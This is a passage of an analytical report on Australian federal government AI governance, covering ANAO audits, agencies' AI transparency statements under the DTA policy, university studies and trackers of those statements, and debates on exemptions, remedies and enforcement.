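The ATO audit appears to be the only performance audit so far of a federal agency's AI governance, and the ANAO does not appear to have audited the DTA policy itself. Sadler reported in *Digital ID, CDR and AI in the audit office's crosshairs* that the ANAO's 2025–26 work program included a closely related potential audit, *Administration of the frameworks developed by the Digital Transformation Agency*. It would assess how the DTA administers selected frameworks for emerging technologies, but the Auditor-General is not committed to doing the audits listed as potential.

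The ANAO's annual financial audits cover many more agencies in much less depth. By 30 June 2024, 56 entities had told the ANAO that they had adopted AI, up from 27 a year earlier. (The JCPAA's figure of 36 for mid-2023 included other emerging technologies.) The share with an internal policy on AI rose from 44 to 64 per cent, but because more entities were using AI, the number without a policy also grew, from about 15 to 20. Information Age's *Govt agencies ramp up AI but no policies in place* led with the 20 entities that had no policy. Only 15 of the 56 had a policy for checking that their AI was working as it should.

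Those figures are more than two years old. Neither the December 2025 financial audit report nor the ANAO's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* (2026) gives a new count in its summary. Both treat AI mainly as a reason to fix ordinary IT weaknesses, such as former staff who can still log in. IT controls accounted for 45 per cent of findings across all 243 entities in 2024–25, and 71 per cent in the June 2026 report, which covers only 27 of the largest.

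The June 2026 report also comes closest to an ANAO judgement on part of the DTA policy. The ANAO found that, among the 27 entities, every non-corporate entity required by the DTA's standard to publish an AI transparency statement had done so. It also found that the statements varied in detail and did not describe agencies' use of AI clearly or consistently, which made them less meaningful to the public. The ANAO attributed this partly to agencies interpreting the standard differently, and suggested improving the standard and its guidance. The DTA had already reviewed the statements and was working on better advice for agencies. The ANAO does not appear to have compared the statements with the AI that agencies were using, which it could have done in a performance audit.

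## Do agencies follow the policy, and is it strong enough?

By the DTA's count, every agency that the policy binds has now published a transparency statement, though many were late. *AI transparency in government leaderboard*, a review by the law firm Mallesons, puts the share that met the deadline of 28 February 2025 at only 60 per cent. It is harder to establish whether the statements are accurate, current and useful. The best evidence comes from a university study of the statements as they stood in 2025 and a university tracker that records how they change.

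### The search for the statements

Weatherall and colleagues began looking for the statements in August 2025, in a study for the research centre ADM+S. At the time, the DTA didn't publish a list of the statements or of the agencies that had to have one, although agencies had to send it their links. The researchers first ran automated Google searches of government websites, as a technically minded member of the public might, and found 110 links. They then took a list of federal bodies from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy and freedom of information regulator. They matched 198 of the bodies to websites and searched each site, first with software and then by hand. This produced 101 links, which they considered more reliable because they could match each one to an agency. Very few statements had a link in the website's global menu, where the DTA recommended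 putting it.

The researchers published early results in October 2025 in ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, writing that many agencies seemed to be ignoring the policy. The DTA then contacted them, and on 6 November it gave them a list of 92 entities that it considered bound by the policy and, as the researchers understood it, fully compliant. The list included the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the ANAO, both missing from the OAIC's list. It also included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which stopped operating in 2014 and for which the researchers could find neither a website nor a statement.

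The final dataset contained 110 statements, some of them voluntary. The researchers could not find statements for another 30 bodies that they thought might be in scope. According to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), the DTA considers all 30 out of scope, although the news site Region (2026) reported that this was true of only some. Many of the 30 are corporate Commonwealth entities, which the policy only encourages to take part, so the missing statements should not be counted as 30 breaches. These entities include the Reserve Bank, the National Disability Insurance Agency and the Australian Renewable Energy Agency, the last of which the researchers had singled out as a body that should be bound.

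But the researchers were right that the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA's) list was unreliable. The Australian Skills Quality Authority had published a statement but was missing from the list in November. By March 2026, both it and the Net Zero Economy Authority, one of the researchers' 30, appeared among the mandatory statements on the DTA's new central register.

The register was the closest thing to a public reply from the DTA. When the DTA (2026) announced the register on 31 March, it reported that all 94 agencies subject to the standard had met their publishing obligations and that 20 others had published voluntarily. The announcement did not mention the study, whose first recommendation had been to put the statements in one place.

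### What the statements reveal

Of the 110 entities, 14 reported that they did not use AI, and Weatherall and colleagues could not tell whether another five did. The eSafety Commissioner, for example, wrote that it "may employ AI" in various functions, which could refer to the present or the future. Agencies that did use AI most often reported using it for workplace productivity, and very few explained how they monitored or evaluated it. Eleven entities did not say whether they had appointed an accountable official. Fourteen did not address human oversight, although the standard required them to, and seven of those were using AI.

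Some agencies did much better. IP Australia, which registers trade marks and patents, described a fully automated tool that checks trade marks and deals directly with the public. The Australian Research Council gave its accountable official's name, phone number and email address. The Australian Federal Police was less specific, writing that it was exploring ways to "enrich data", which could mean removing noise from a recording or predicting who might commit a crime.

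An agency could also comply with the standard and reveal almost nothing. The standard required agencies to disclose any AI that the public might deal with directly, or be significantly affected by, without human review. The Treasury stated that it had no such use. A reader cannot tell whether the Treasury's AI has no significant effect on the public, or has one but with an official involved. Nineteen of the 110 statements repeated or paraphrased the standard in this way. The researchers blamed the drafting of the standard, not the agencies.

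The DTA has since rewritten the standard. Agencies must now say separately whether the public may interact directly with their AI and whether it may significantly affect the public, and briefly describe any such uses. This removes most of the ambiguity. The researchers had also wanted agencies to say whether any AI made decisions without human involvement, but the new standard does not require this. It also drops the earlier requirement that agencies cover their compliance with legislation, on which the researchers had wanted more detail.

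### How the statements change

Ben Swift of the Australian National University began archiving the statements on 11 November 2025, during the launch of the government's AI plan for the public service. His program saves a copy of each one every day. By June 2026 it had recorded 436 changes across 112 statements, according to APS AI Tracker's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*. The tracker listed three agencies as not having published a statement. This does not prove that any of them broke the rules, because APS AI Tracker's *About this tracker* describes its classification of agencies' duties as a best-effort reading.

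Swift (2025) writes in *APS AI Tracker* that many agencies have adopted the DTA's model statement almost wholesale. By June, the tracker had found 175 clusters of shared passages. Some matches are trivial, such as a page title that appears on 19 agencies' statements, and a government that wants comparable statements should expect some common wording. Shared answers are more worrying. The DTA and the NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission, which regulates disability services, used almost identical sentences to say that no AI affected the public without a human intermediary, a formula that Weatherall and colleagues had criticised.

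The commission's statement also shows how quickly a disclosure can go out of date. When tracking began, the commission still told the public that it did not use AI, externally or internally. In February 2026 it replaced that statement with one describing its use of Microsoft's Copilot Chat and a contact system that transcribes calls and assesses callers' sentiment. It also planned to use language models to label complaints and incident reports, for example by noting that a person had been injured or was a child. The archived text in APS AI Tracker's *NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission* confirms this, but does not show when the commission began using Copilot Chat or the contact system.

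An AI model writes the APS AI Tracker's summaries of changes, and they can make a change look more important than it is. On 4 December 2026 the tracker reported that the commission had started labelling documents and had removed a line saying AI made no regulatory decisions. But the tracker's profile of the new statement records that the commission still says AI makes no regulatory decisions. The line was removed from one part of the statement, so the commission had not necessarily changed its position.

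In February 2026, the Department of Veterans' Affairs dropped a promise to review its AI transparency statement annually or when its AI use changed significantly, according to a word-by-word comparison in APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs*. The department has since updated the statement several times and now promises, in DVA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, to do so as it introduces more AI. Dropping the earlier promise did not break the policy, because the department belongs to the exempt defence portfolio and publishes its statement voluntarily.

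The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which is bound by the policy, appears to have missed its annual update. The next version after its statement of 28 February 2025 was dated 1 May 2026, according to the AI-written summary in APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet*. If that is right, the earlier statement was 13 months old when the DTA announced that all 94 agencies had met their publishing obligations. The DTA was presumably counting agencies that had published a statement, whether or not it was current. It also said in the announcement that it was exploring how to make sure agencies updated their statements.

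The DTA's own statement needed an update too. A May 2026 copy in APS AI Tracker's *Digital Transformation Agency* names two accountable officials but assigns some of their duties to a chief technology officer who is no longer an accountable official.

Most duties under version 2.0 are not yet due, so there is little evidence on whether agencies comply with them. The Department of Social Services publishes a table of its own progress. The department listed most items as in development in January 2026 and had an approved AI strategy by July, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. The tracker's summaries are inconsistent about how far the department had progressed with its use case register.

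### Should the public see individual uses?

Weatherall and colleagues want agencies to describe their AI uses and governance arrangements in their transparency statements, and eventually want the central register to list uses or systems. They found specific examples the most useful part of the statements. Someone who does not know that an agency uses AI on their application cannot ask about it or object. Precedents abroad include a British standard for recording government algorithms and public registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki.

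The DTA intended the statements to be a high-level overview, and it lets agencies add more. An agency may have good reasons to withhold some entries, such as those that would reveal how it detects fraud, but most uses are much less sensitive. Technology companies have objected to sharing their algorithms, but an agency can name a tool and explain its purpose without revealing how the supplier built it.

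Version 2.0 partly addresses this criticism. Agencies will have to compile the information in their registers, so publishing it would take little extra work, but the policy does not require them to. The DTA's own statement briefly describes two uses and refers to an internal register for the details.

### Can agencies assess themselves?

Nobody outside an agency has to approve its risk ratings or check that its statement is accurate. Weatherall and colleagues recommended that the DTA or another body at least check that each statement makes clear whether the agency uses AI, describes the uses informatively and gives the public a way to contact the accountable official.

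There is a reasonable case for self-assessment, because staff usually know their system and the people it affects better than a central reviewer would. They can also start at the design stage, when changes are easier to make. When it announced version 2.0's assessment tool, the DTA (2026) argued that agencies would identify risks early with stronger governance of each use. That depends on staff doing the assessments, and Tax Office staff often did not do theirs.

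Version 2.0 partly fixes that problem. The DTA will see in the registers when each use was last assessed, so it could notice a missing assessment. It would have more trouble noticing an unregistered use or a risk that staff rated too low. The boards and senior executives who oversee high-risk uses also work for the agency using the AI.

### Who should be exempt?

Brookes noted that the exemption for defence and intelligence covers many likely high-risk uses of AI. The government justifies the exemption on national security grounds, since describing how a spy agency uses AI could help the people it watches. Intelligence agencies have a separate watchdog, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who reviews whether they act lawfully and properly.

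This argument is weaker for the civilian parts of the defence portfolio. Veterans' Affairs decides compensation claims, and it uses AI to extract information from emails for claims triage and to interpret what veterans write on their claims. It says staff make all the decisions. Veterans' Affairs publishes a statement voluntarily, though a welfare agency doing similar work would be required to. A narrower exemption could protect secret work without exempting whole portfolios.

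The gap for corporate entities may matter more to the public. The National Disability Insurance Agency funds support for disabled people, but the policy does not bind it, and Weatherall and colleagues could not find a statement from it. Version 2.0 kept the same scope, so it does not address this criticism.

### What can an affected person do?

The DTA policy does not give people the explanation the Law Council wanted or the way to seek review that the Robodebt Royal Commission proposed.

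Other laws fill some of the gap. People can already request written reasons for many federal decisions and appeal to a tribunal or court, whether or not the agency used AI. Weatherall and colleagues add that freedom of information law arguably already requires agencies to publish details of some AI uses. But an official's written reasons may not explain why a model flagged the case.

Version 2.0 requires agencies to give the public a way to report AI safety concerns, and the rewritten standard requires contact details for enquiries. People could use these to complain, but they would not be entitled to an explanation or a new decision. An internal policy is poorly suited to creating such rights, so this criticism will apply until Parliament legislates.

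### Who should enforce the rules?

Weatherall and colleagues asked the DTA to consider what should happen to agencies that do not comply. The monitoring body that the Royal Commission proposed would go further, because it could examine a system before anyone complained and compare agencies that make the same mistake. The Auditor-General can already investigate without a complaint, but not at every agency.

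The best argument against a new monitor is that it would overlap with the Auditor-General, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, and compete with them for scarce technical staff. The government could instead expand one of these bodies, an option the Royal Commission left open. Agencies have also responded to mild pressure, since those that missed the first deadline published later without penalties. This is decent evidence that reminders can get agencies to produce a statement, but the vague and outdated statements suggest that reminders do less to improve quality.

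Version 2.0 adds no penalties and no independent monitor. The planned AI Review Committee would only advise. The criticism stands.

### A policy or a law?

The government's main argument for relying on a policy rather than a law is that a policy can be updated quickly. The Digital Transformation Agency writes in version 2.0 that the policy will evolve because the technology is changing quickly. The agency's record supports this argument, as it replaced the first policy after 15 months and rewrote the transparency standard within a year of the study that criticised it. The promised law on automated decisions has moved more slowly.

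The ACS (2025), a professional body for technology workers, presented version 2.0 of the policy to its members as a stronger framework with clear accountability and oversight. It listed "transparent AI strategies" among the new requirements, but this overstates what the policy requires, because agencies only have to communicate their strategic position to staff.

The DTA can change the policy quickly without a vote in Parliament, whether to strengthen or weaken it. Weatherall and colleagues do not insist on legislation, but they argue that more may be needed if light-touch guidance fails to make agencies accountable. A short Act could give people a right to an explanation and give a monitor the power to demand records, while the DTA kept control of details that need frequent revision, such as the risk matrix and the assessment tool. That right and the monitor's power should not need to change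 with each new model, so speed is a weak reason to leave them out of legislation.
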